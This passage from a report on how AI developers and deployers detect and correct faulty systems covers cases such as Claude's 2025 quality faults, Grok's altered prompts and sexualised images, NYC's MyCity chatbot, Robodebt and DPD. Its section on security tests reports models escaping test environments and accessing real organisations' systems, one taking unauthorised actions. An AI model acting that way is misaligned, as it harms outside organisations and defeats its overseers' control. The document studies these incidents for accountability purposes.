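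OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The company was willing to stop a model because of what staff had seen it do, without waiting for a failed test. But interrupting an internal trial is much easier than delaying a launch to hundreds of millions of people.

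### Two years of complaints about Claude

OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days. Anthropic's users also noticed when the quality of its model Claude fell in August 2025, but the company took weeks to confirm that they were right. The systems that run the model had three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, and by 16 September on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's | Worse answers |
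| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the incident had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change.

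Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Anthropic attributes the delay to early complaints that were hard to distinguish from the usual ones and to tests that missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It says privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Those rules slowed detection, but few customers would want Anthropic to drop them.

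Nothing in the account suggests that teams passed the problem back and forth, as they did at the invented bank. But a company would have little reason to publish that, and Anthropic doesn't say who received the complaints or who could order a rollback.

Anthropic's public log from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), makes the correction look quicker than the later account does. On 9 September the log listed the routing fault as resolved, with an end date of 4 September, when Anthropic had only begun to deploy the fix. Someone relying on the log would have put the execution lag at zero instead of up to 12 days.

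Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. In March 2026, users began to complain about Claude Code. This time, according to Anthropic, staff could immediately confirm that the systems that had failed in 2025 were working properly. But they could not at first reproduce the problems users described, which turned out to have three causes. One was the 25-word limit in the prompt, which lasted four days.

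Another cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to reduce the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible so that people could change it, but most kept the new default. On 7 April, 34 days after the change, the company restored the old one. Most of that delay was probably decision lag, since the complaints had started early. The company may have been reluctant to abandon its own decision, like the students in Staw's experiment. But it was also reasonable to try a smaller remedy first, since some users had asked for faster answers.

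The remaining cause was a bug in a change that Anthropic released on 26 March. The change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed reviews by several people and by software, and several kinds of automated test. Staff had also used the program themselves, but an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

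More reviewers of the same kind would probably have missed the bug too. Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code, along with related code from elsewhere in the company, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. This was a single trial, but it fits the argument that an extra reviewer helps most when it has different abilities or evidence from the others.

After this second episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. These are sensible ways to detect problems sooner. Neither year's promises cover who decides on a correction, even though the 4 March change lasted the longest of the three and users complained about it early.

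### Grok's altered instructions

Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, so the public can see its faults almost immediately. In February 2025, users found that it was refusing to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025).

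Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone again altered Grok's prompt, and it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, it then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had got round its review process, but did not identify the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

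In both cases one employee could change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else's agreement. This supports requiring review by more than one person, but only for new changes. A company can require two people to approve a change to a prompt and still let any one person on duty restore the previous version, which colleagues have already reviewed.

xAI promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to another part of the system added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. One of them told it not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. As at Knight Capital, where a new program reactivated Power Peg, a change elsewhere had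 brought obsolete code back into use.

According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. They did not switch off Grok's replies on X until 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. Knight's technicians also looked for the cause while the system kept running. Grok was much easier to stop safely than Knight's system, because xAI could disable the replies on X without interrupting its other services.

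It is unclear whether users or xAI staff noticed the posts first. In a same-day statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly. In its later statement, xAI mentioned only what staff observed. It also did not explain why the monitoring team it had promised in May did not stop the posts overnight, or say whether that team existed yet.

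### Grok's sexualised images

xAI took much longer to deal with its next major fault. Far more is public about this one, because a regulator demanded answers. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) examines both xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs X. The two have been sister companies since March 2025.

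On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit pictures on X with Grok, including pictures that other users had posted. Within days people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, often by replying to a picture and tagging Grok's public account. The companies told the commissioner that they became aware of this on 28 December. X Corp. started its crisis protocol that day, and staff searched for offending images and removed them.

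The companies did not introduce new technical barriers until 8 January, when xAI blocked the public account from producing sexualised images of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reports that lawmakers and victims called the subscriber limit "insulting" and "not effective". The block on sexualised images did not cover the version of Grok built into X, or Grok's separate app and website, until 14 January. In an announcement that day, quoted by DW, X said the restrictions applied to paying subscribers too.

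The delay probably did a great deal of harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another estimate put the total at 1.8 million. These estimates work out to between 160,000 and 270,000 images a day. The commissioner took no position on the exact number but called the response "insufficient and untimely".

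Either company could presumably have removed the editing button on 28 December, and xAI had shown in July that it could switch off Grok's replies on X. Switching off all image editing would have blocked harmless requests too, but it would have given the companies time to build a narrower block. They did not explain to the commissioner why they had left editing on. They argued instead that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, which is close to Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability.

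The companies' risk assessments show how two organisations can both leave the same duty unmet. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model, but did not update the assessment to cover its replacement until March 2026, eight months after the replacement came into use. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the public account, which it considered just another way to reach existing services. As a result, neither company had properly assessed the danger of a bot that alters people's photographs and posts the results in public. This happened even though the companies had common ownership, so it could easily happen with a developer and a deployer that are unconnected.

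X Corp. wrote in its updated assessment that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol. It told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the starting number. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok's image generator until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted other recommendations, including an annual audit by an outside firm. In June 2026 the commissioner still could not conclude that they had resolved the problem.

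Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its own investigation into X on 12 January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom had begun to decide whether X had met its legal duties. The article also cited findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented. The execution lag may therefore have lasted many months.

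### Security tests that reached real companies

Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually in an artificial environment and with the normal safeguards switched off. In 2026, several developers found that models had left these environments and entered the systems of real organisations.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Not covered here |
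| 30 July | Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic, in a review of past tests |
| 4 August | Anthropic, one incident | The UK AI Security Institute, in its own testing |
| 9 September | Anthropic, one incident | Anthropic, in a further review |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found in the first review, in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment that another company supplied, or while interacting with one, and gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in the incident that the UK institute reported had given the model internet access on purpose, and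 it then took actions they had not authorised.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 test records and missed the fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

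Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). So did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic found its four cases by reading old records, so authority to stop the tests could have helped only if a person or program had been monitoring them as they ran. Because an outside supplier was involved, each side could also have assumed that the other had checked the connection, although the disclosures do not establish this.

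### What the companies leave out

Most of these accounts are a few pages long and come from the company at fault, whereas the bank inquiries drew on interviews and millions of internal documents. A developer can choose when its timeline starts and which causes to mention. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly blame gaps in their tests, which is plausible, but they would be less likely to disclose an argument between two teams or a manager's refusal to delay a launch. The gaps in xAI's and X Corp.'s risk assessments became public only because a regulator asked for the assessments.

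The cases are also few and come mainly from popular chatbots and a programming assistant whose users complain loudly. Faults that users enjoy or cannot see are probably under-represented. A developer that publishes nothing may look more reliable than one that admits its mistakes, and outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies corrected quietly or never found. The typical lag could be shorter or longer than the lags in the table.

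The table covers faults that occurred in released products and have a known start. It has no column for who decided on the correction, because none of the companies disclosed this. In most cases the total delay is known, but not how long each lag lasted. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company needed better monitoring or someone with clearer authority to act.

| Incident | First to notice | Detection lag | Decision lag | Execution lag | Total |
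|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | None | About 3 days | 1 to 2 days | About 5 days |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A few hours |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Users or staff | At most 13 hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 16 hours |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | Users | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to 12 days, longer on Amazon's cloud | Up to 6 weeks, longer on Amazon's cloud |
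| Claude's corrupted output, August 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 8 days |
| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 | The public | 4 to 5 days | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 3 weeks until the block covered every version, which did not end the problem |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning, March 2026 | Users | Short, but no date disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 34 days |
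| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | Users | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | Anthropic, in wider tests | At most 4 days | Almost none | Almost none | 4 days |

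## AI in use: cases and surveys from deploying organisations

When Anthropic's servers mishandled some requests in August 2025, companies whose products depended on the affected versions of Claude could get worse answers without having changed anything. For weeks, Anthropic could not have told them what was wrong. Many organisations that use AI similarly receive complaints about a model that another company controls.

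A deployer often sees harm first because it deals with the people affected. It also knows things that the developer's tests are unlikely to cover, such as its own fees or the local law. But it usually cannot retrain the model, and it may not find out when the developer changes the model. Using a fixed version makes unnoticed changes less likely until the developer retires that version, but it does not protect against faults in the developer's servers.

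The deployer can still correct the system itself, normally without the developer's consent. It can change its prompt, add a filter, restrict the topics, show prepared text instead of generated answers, pass questions to staff, change supplier or take the system offline. The invented bank asked for a rollback on day 16, then waited five days before using a correction that had been under its control from the start.

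New York City took 22 months to switch off a chatbot that had given unlawful advice, and the Australian government took more than four years to stop an unlawful method of calculating debts. The delivery firm DPD disabled a misbehaving chatbot within about a day. All three could have stopped their systems without asking a supplier.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. In late March 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY revealed that it was telling them that illegal practices were allowed. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

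| Who | Part in the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Mayor Eric Adams | Announced it, and decided to keep it online |
| Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) | Ran and maintained it |
| Department of Small Business Services | Worked on it with a contractor, Nuvalence, and vouched for it in public |
| Microsoft | Supplied the AI service |

The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, told the city council that the agreement with Microsoft was not part of the public record. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Microsoft was obliged to help correct wrong answers.

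Adams said on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot would stay online while "the team" fixed it. The city added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot that day whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later upgraded the model, improved some answers, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

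That autumn, council members tried to find out whether the repairs had worked. citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024) records the city's technology commissioner, Matthew Fraser, saying that OTI staff maintained the chatbot and collected data on its accuracy. But another OTI official, Alex Foard, told a council member that he was "not the business owner of that particular tool" (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). Foard could not say how OTI had tested the chatbot before launch, and thought that its "direct business owners" had to judge whether it was effective. He may have been the wrong person to ask, but he did not name the person who could have answered.

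In March 2025 OTI extended the chatbot to questions about city services in general. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. The chatbot gave different answers to identical questions, and sometimes its answer depended on whether the user typed "NYC" or "nyc".

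OTI and the auditors disagreed about how bad this was. OTI put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%, but it had left some questions out of the calculation. The auditors counted every question and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also noted that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer that summer had disliked it. OTI replied that negative ratings were only about 2.25% of all answers. Both figures can be right, because users had asked more than 2,200 questions and rated very few of the answers. People who rate answers are probably unhappier than the rest, but OTI had no grounds for counting everyone else as satisfied.

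The auditors recommended reviewing whether to continue the wider MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million and involved about 50 suppliers. They also wanted OTI to test the chatbot systematically for faults. OTI disagreed with all seven recommendations, and the auditors could not compel it to accept any.

A change of mayor led New York City to shut down its AI chatbot. A member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the news reports and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani announced the decision in late January 2026, calling the chatbot "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February. If the news reports count as the first warning, the detection lag was about six months, the decision lag was 22 months and the execution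 lag was about a week.

The lack of an owner explains at most part of the 22 months. Foard's answers suggest some confusion within OTI, but Adams had the authority to stop the chatbot and chose not to. He had promoted it as part of a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", which made it awkward to withdraw. His successor had no such attachment, and had a political reason to cancel it because he faced a budget gap that he blamed on Adams. The Californian banks that wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers left followed the same pattern.

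The harm probably also fell during those months. The auditors mostly describe refusals and inconsistent answers, which are less dangerous than telling an employer to take workers' tips, so the city's partial corrections may have removed some of the worst advice. But the city could have been more cautious and had the chatbot return only links to official pages on employment and housing law until someone had checked its answers.

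### Robodebt's legal warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning. It is relevant here because the software worked much as its designers intended, and the fault was in the rules they gave it. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy.

Australians on benefits reported their income each fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt compared these reports with the income employers had declared to the tax office, often as a single annual figure. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

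Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income becomes A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the system demands money back. Previously, DHS staff had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details where necessary. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

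The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme traced a series of legal warnings. Most of the dates below come from the Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | DSS's own lawyers doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | DSS apparently did not send DHS the advice at the time |
| February 2015 | DHS tells ministers that, according to DSS, the law would have to change | The proposal that went to cabinet in March left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
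| By mid-2018 | Members of a tribunal set aside debts based only on averaging | DHS reworked those cases and went on averaging in others |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice to DSS says averaging is not permissible | Nobody had it finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers tell DHS that averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the court | DHS recalculated that debt and set about getting the Solicitor-General's opinion |
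| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Commission found no evidence DSS had passed on the 2014 advice at the time. But three months later, DHS itself mentioned DSS's objection to ministers. DSS then dropped the objection, which is harder to explain.

Two official inquiries disagree about who knew that the proposal still relied on averaging. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved had believed otherwise. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had deliberately misled two DSS officials by telling them it would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had relied on assurances from DHS but did not make sure that DHS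 kept to them. The later inquiry focused on six people and questioned all of them, so it is probably the better guide to what each one knew. On either account, DSS withdrew its objection without checking what DHS went on to build.

Cabinet ministers were poorly placed to notice because the proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio and they worked mainly from summaries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that the minister, Scott Morrison, had reasonably relied on his department's assurance that no new law was needed. TSB's directors relied on a similar assurance when they approved the bank's migration.

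By January 2017 the press was running many stories about wrong debts, and DHS paused the online system to improve it. The pause showed that DHS could stop the system, but DHS did not use the pause to abandon averaging. By the end of January it had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was already examining the scheme. Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. DSS also supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or case. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited this conclusion whenever anyone challenged the scheme.

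An extra reviewer therefore made the scheme harder to stop. The Ombudsman was formally independent but relied on the departments for much of the evidence, so the review shared their errors and concealments. This is Sagan's common-mode problem, except that some of the people supplying the evidence were being dishonest.

Robodebt ran for four years and four months, from July 2015 to November 2019. The first warning came before the launch, so detection was not delayed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Robodebt was the largest part of the original budget measure, which was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

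Individual officials answered for little of this while the scheme was running. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who still worked there received penalties, ranging from reprimands to demotions. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported the taskforce's view that no one person was wholly to blame and that some senior staff had deflected accountability for work they had delegated, a pattern that Thompson's "many hands" describes well.

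Besides shared duties, the National Anti-Corruption Commission blames a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager at DHS and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. A single owner inside DHS would have faced the same pressure to deliver savings, so someone at DSS with a duty to inspect the finished system and the authority to halt it would have been more likely to stop it.

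Two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the lost warnings. The departments should share legal advice wherever their work overlaps, and they should finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Under the second rule, DSS would have had to finalise the August 2018 draft or explain the delay by November 2018, 12 months before averaging ended. The rule would not have forced DSS to follow the advice, but a named official would have found the advice much harder to ignore in writing.

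### DPD switches off its chatbot in a day

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a DPD customer in Britain, could not get the company's chatbot to help find a missing parcel. He persuaded it to swear at him and to write a poem about how useless it was, then posted the conversation on X, where it spread quickly. DPD told the BBC that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that the company had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat.

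DPD had several advantages over New York. It took no legal expertise to see that the chatbot should not swear at customers, and the company was facing public ridicule. Customers could still reach human staff, so DPD could switch off the AI with little disruption. It also had a recent update to consider as a possible cause, although it did not need to establish the cause before acting.

DPD did not disclose who made the decision, so the case provides little evidence about whether its chatbot had a clear owner. The timing also comes from DPD's own account. Still, the case shows how quickly a deployer can act when it can shut down part of a system and keep the service running. New York had the same option, since the official web pages its chatbot drew on were still available.

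### Who is in charge, according to surveys

Three cases cannot establish how most organisations divide these duties. Surveys cover many more organisations, but in much less detail. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The State of AI* (March 2025). Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, respondents said two leaders were in charge.

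Two leaders may divide the work sensibly, with one running the systems and the other checking them, or they may leave part of the job undone, as Credit Suisse's two co-heads did. The survey results do not show which is the case. "Overseeing governance" is also vague, and a chief executive who oversees it may not know who can switch off a particular chatbot outside working hours.

McKinsey found that oversight by the chief executive was among the practices most closely linked to higher reported profits from AI. This is weak evidence that having an accountable owner helps. Chief executives may take more interest in AI where it is already making money, and respondents estimated the profits themselves. McKinsey also sells advice to chief executives on how to use AI, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

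In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI said that it had caused at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third of respondents reported one that stemmed from inaccuracy.

ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled just over 3,000 such professionals in 2025, and 28% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive policy on AI. Respondents are closer to the systems than most executives, but they have a professional interest in more controls, and ISACA sells training and certificates in AI auditing. Having a policy also does not mean that anyone has the authority to stop an AI system.

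Surveys like these record what people believe about their employers. Respondents who say that someone is in charge may be wrong, and those who don't know may work somewhere with an excellent procedure that nobody has explained to them. Respondents may also come from organisations that are unusually interested in AI. Most importantly, a questionnaire can't measure how long a shutdown would take. A company could find out through an unannounced drill, in which it reports an invented fault to the help desk and times how long the report takes to reach someone able and willing to stop the system.

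### Responsibility along the supply chain

Even a company that passes such a drill depends on its suppliers to make corrections it can't make itself. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that several organisations usually produce an AI system's behaviour together, each controlling a part of it. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can no longer see who else is involved. A city that rents a language model through a cloud company may know little about who can change it, as TSB knew little about its supplier's subcontractors.

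Engineers' attitudes can make accountability more diffuse. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI. Software engineers habitually divide systems into modules so that each team can work without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus found that this habit also shaped what people felt responsible for. Those who made general-purpose components tended to think that harm depended on how customers used them, while those who used the components felt unable to change them.

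Both views are partly true, as were the reasons the six teams at the invented bank had for waiting. The interviews are good evidence of how engineers think about responsibility, but a sample of 27 cannot show how often such thinking delays a correction. Dividing work into modules also has benefits. A small firm can use a capable model without employing anyone who could build one, and the model's developer could not check every customer's fees.

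*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the organisations in a supply chain as a network and examines two problems within it. Explanations of a model's decisions become less reliable as they pass along the chain, and a base model developer's choices affect the products that others build by training the model further. A deployer may therefore receive a misleading explanation of a fault, and may be unable to remove the fault by adjusting its own version.

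This research gives deployers a reason to use the contract to secure notice of model changes, a contact at the developer who can order a rollback, and agreement on what evidence that person will require. Agreeing on the evidence before anything goes wrong would keep them from losing time over it, as the invented bank did. But a contract covers only the duties the parties thought of, and the Apple Card contract did not prevent disputes from lapsing. European law also gives deployers some duties to monitor high-risk AI systems, whatever their contracts say. A small deployer may have little power to negotiate with a large developer, so its most dependable protection is a correction it can make alone, such as switching off the model and showing customers a page of checked answers instead.

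## What laws and company policies say about who must correct a model

A small deployer may be unable to negotiate good terms with a large developer, but a law can impose duties on both. How much a law helps depends on who may stop a system, who must decide, how quickly they must act, and whether the duty covers ordinary misbehaviour after launch or only catastrophes. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, although its most relevant duties do not apply yet. California and New York have passed laws about catastrophes that let each company choose the decision-makers.

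| Law or code | Who may stop the system | Who must decide | Time limit for correction | Ordinary misbehaviour | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | The provider | Left to the provider | "Immediately" | In high-risk systems only | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, deployers | The deployer | Left to the deployer | No number of days | In high-risk systems only | Starts on the same dates |
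| EU code of practice | The developer | Executives in charge of research or products | None | Only if it causes serious harm | Voluntary, in use |
| California's SB 53 | Not specified | Left to the developer | None | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not specified | Left to the developer | None | No | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Providers under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties to correct a system apply to "high-risk" AI. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the high-risk areas, including employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. A chatbot that quotes bank fees would probably fall outside them, as would New York City's business chatbot. Robodebt dealt with benefits, which are an essential service, but it may not count as AI under the Act, because it applied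 fixed rules and the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs.

The main duties belong to the provider. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* defines the provider as the organisation that develops or commissions a high-risk system and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissioned a credit-scoring system based on another company's language model could therefore be the provider. It would then have to correct the system even though it could not retrain the model.

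*Article 17* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The framework must cover monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. The article doesn't list correction separately, though it presumably belongs to the provider's strategy for complying with the Act. A provider could satisfy the article by dividing each task among several teams, as long as it wrote the division down. A written division would help a company whose staff don't know who does what, but it would not have given the invented bank an accountable owner.

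A draft European standard would be a little stricter. According to the German engineering association VDE, it would have providers assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation. Smaller companies may apply Article 17 in a simpler form. Financial institutions can meet most of the article by following their existing governance rules, so a European bank might not need a new arrangement for AI.

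*Article 20* requires a provider that has "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to tell the deployers. The duty can therefore begin before the provider is certain of a breach. Under a similar rule, Commonwealth Bank might have had to act on two unreported deposits before anyone proved that thousands more had gone unreported.

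Article 20 is weak because it applies only when a system breaches the Act. A recruitment system might give bad answers for weeks while its provider argued that it still met every requirement. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately, together with any deployer that reported the danger. The provider does not have to wait for the result of that investigation before correcting the system, so it need not repeat Knight Capital's mistake.

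### Deployers must suspend a dangerous system

The Act gives deployers a clearer duty to stop using a dangerous system. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It does not need the provider's agreement or an explanation of the fault. If the invented bank's chatbot had been a high-risk system with a dangerous fault, the bank would have had to suspend it while supplier management collected examples for the developer.

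Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button. These requirements come close to giving overseers stop authority, but the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A deployer might let an employee reject a single automated decision but not take the whole service offline, and could argue that the employee had the necessary authority. It would be safer for the deployer to state in writing that the overseer can suspend the system without asking anyone.

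Because deployers must suspend a system that might be dangerous, they will sometimes suspend harmless ones. That is reasonable where a mistake could make someone lose a job or a benefit, as long as staff can do the work by hand in the meantime. If they can't, the suspension may harm the people the system serves.

### When the European duties begin

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

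Even then, high-risk systems already in use before the rules begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the text of the Act in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies the cost of reworking products that may be running well. But it could also discourage thorough correction, because redesigning a faulty system would bring it under the Act, while patching it might not.

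The date from which providers must report serious incidents is less clear. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the duty began on 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, however, gives the later dates for reporting too. Its reading makes more practical sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

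The amending law also prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This change took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026, almost a year after Grok began producing such images in large numbers. A ban makes it easier to decide to correct a model, because nobody at the company has to weigh the harm against the product's popularity.

### Exact deadlines for reports, vague ones for corrections

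The laws are much more precise about when a company must report a fault than about when it must fix one.

| Event | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days | No separate limit | No separate limit |
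| Death | 10 days | 10 days | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| "Critical safety incident", as state law defines it | Not used | Not used | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not used | Not used | 24 hours | 24 hours |

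The European limits are maximums, and a provider that establishes a link between its system and the harm sooner must report it immediately. The time limit runs from when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly can take months to notice a fault and still report it on time. This is hard to avoid because companies can't report incidents they don't know about. The deadlines therefore need to be combined with a duty to monitor, which the AI Act also imposes.

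A company can also report a fault on time without correcting it. X Corp. and xAI learned on 28 December 2025 that people were using Grok to make sexualised images. A 15-day reporting limit would have expired on 12 January, two days before the companies blocked such images in every version.

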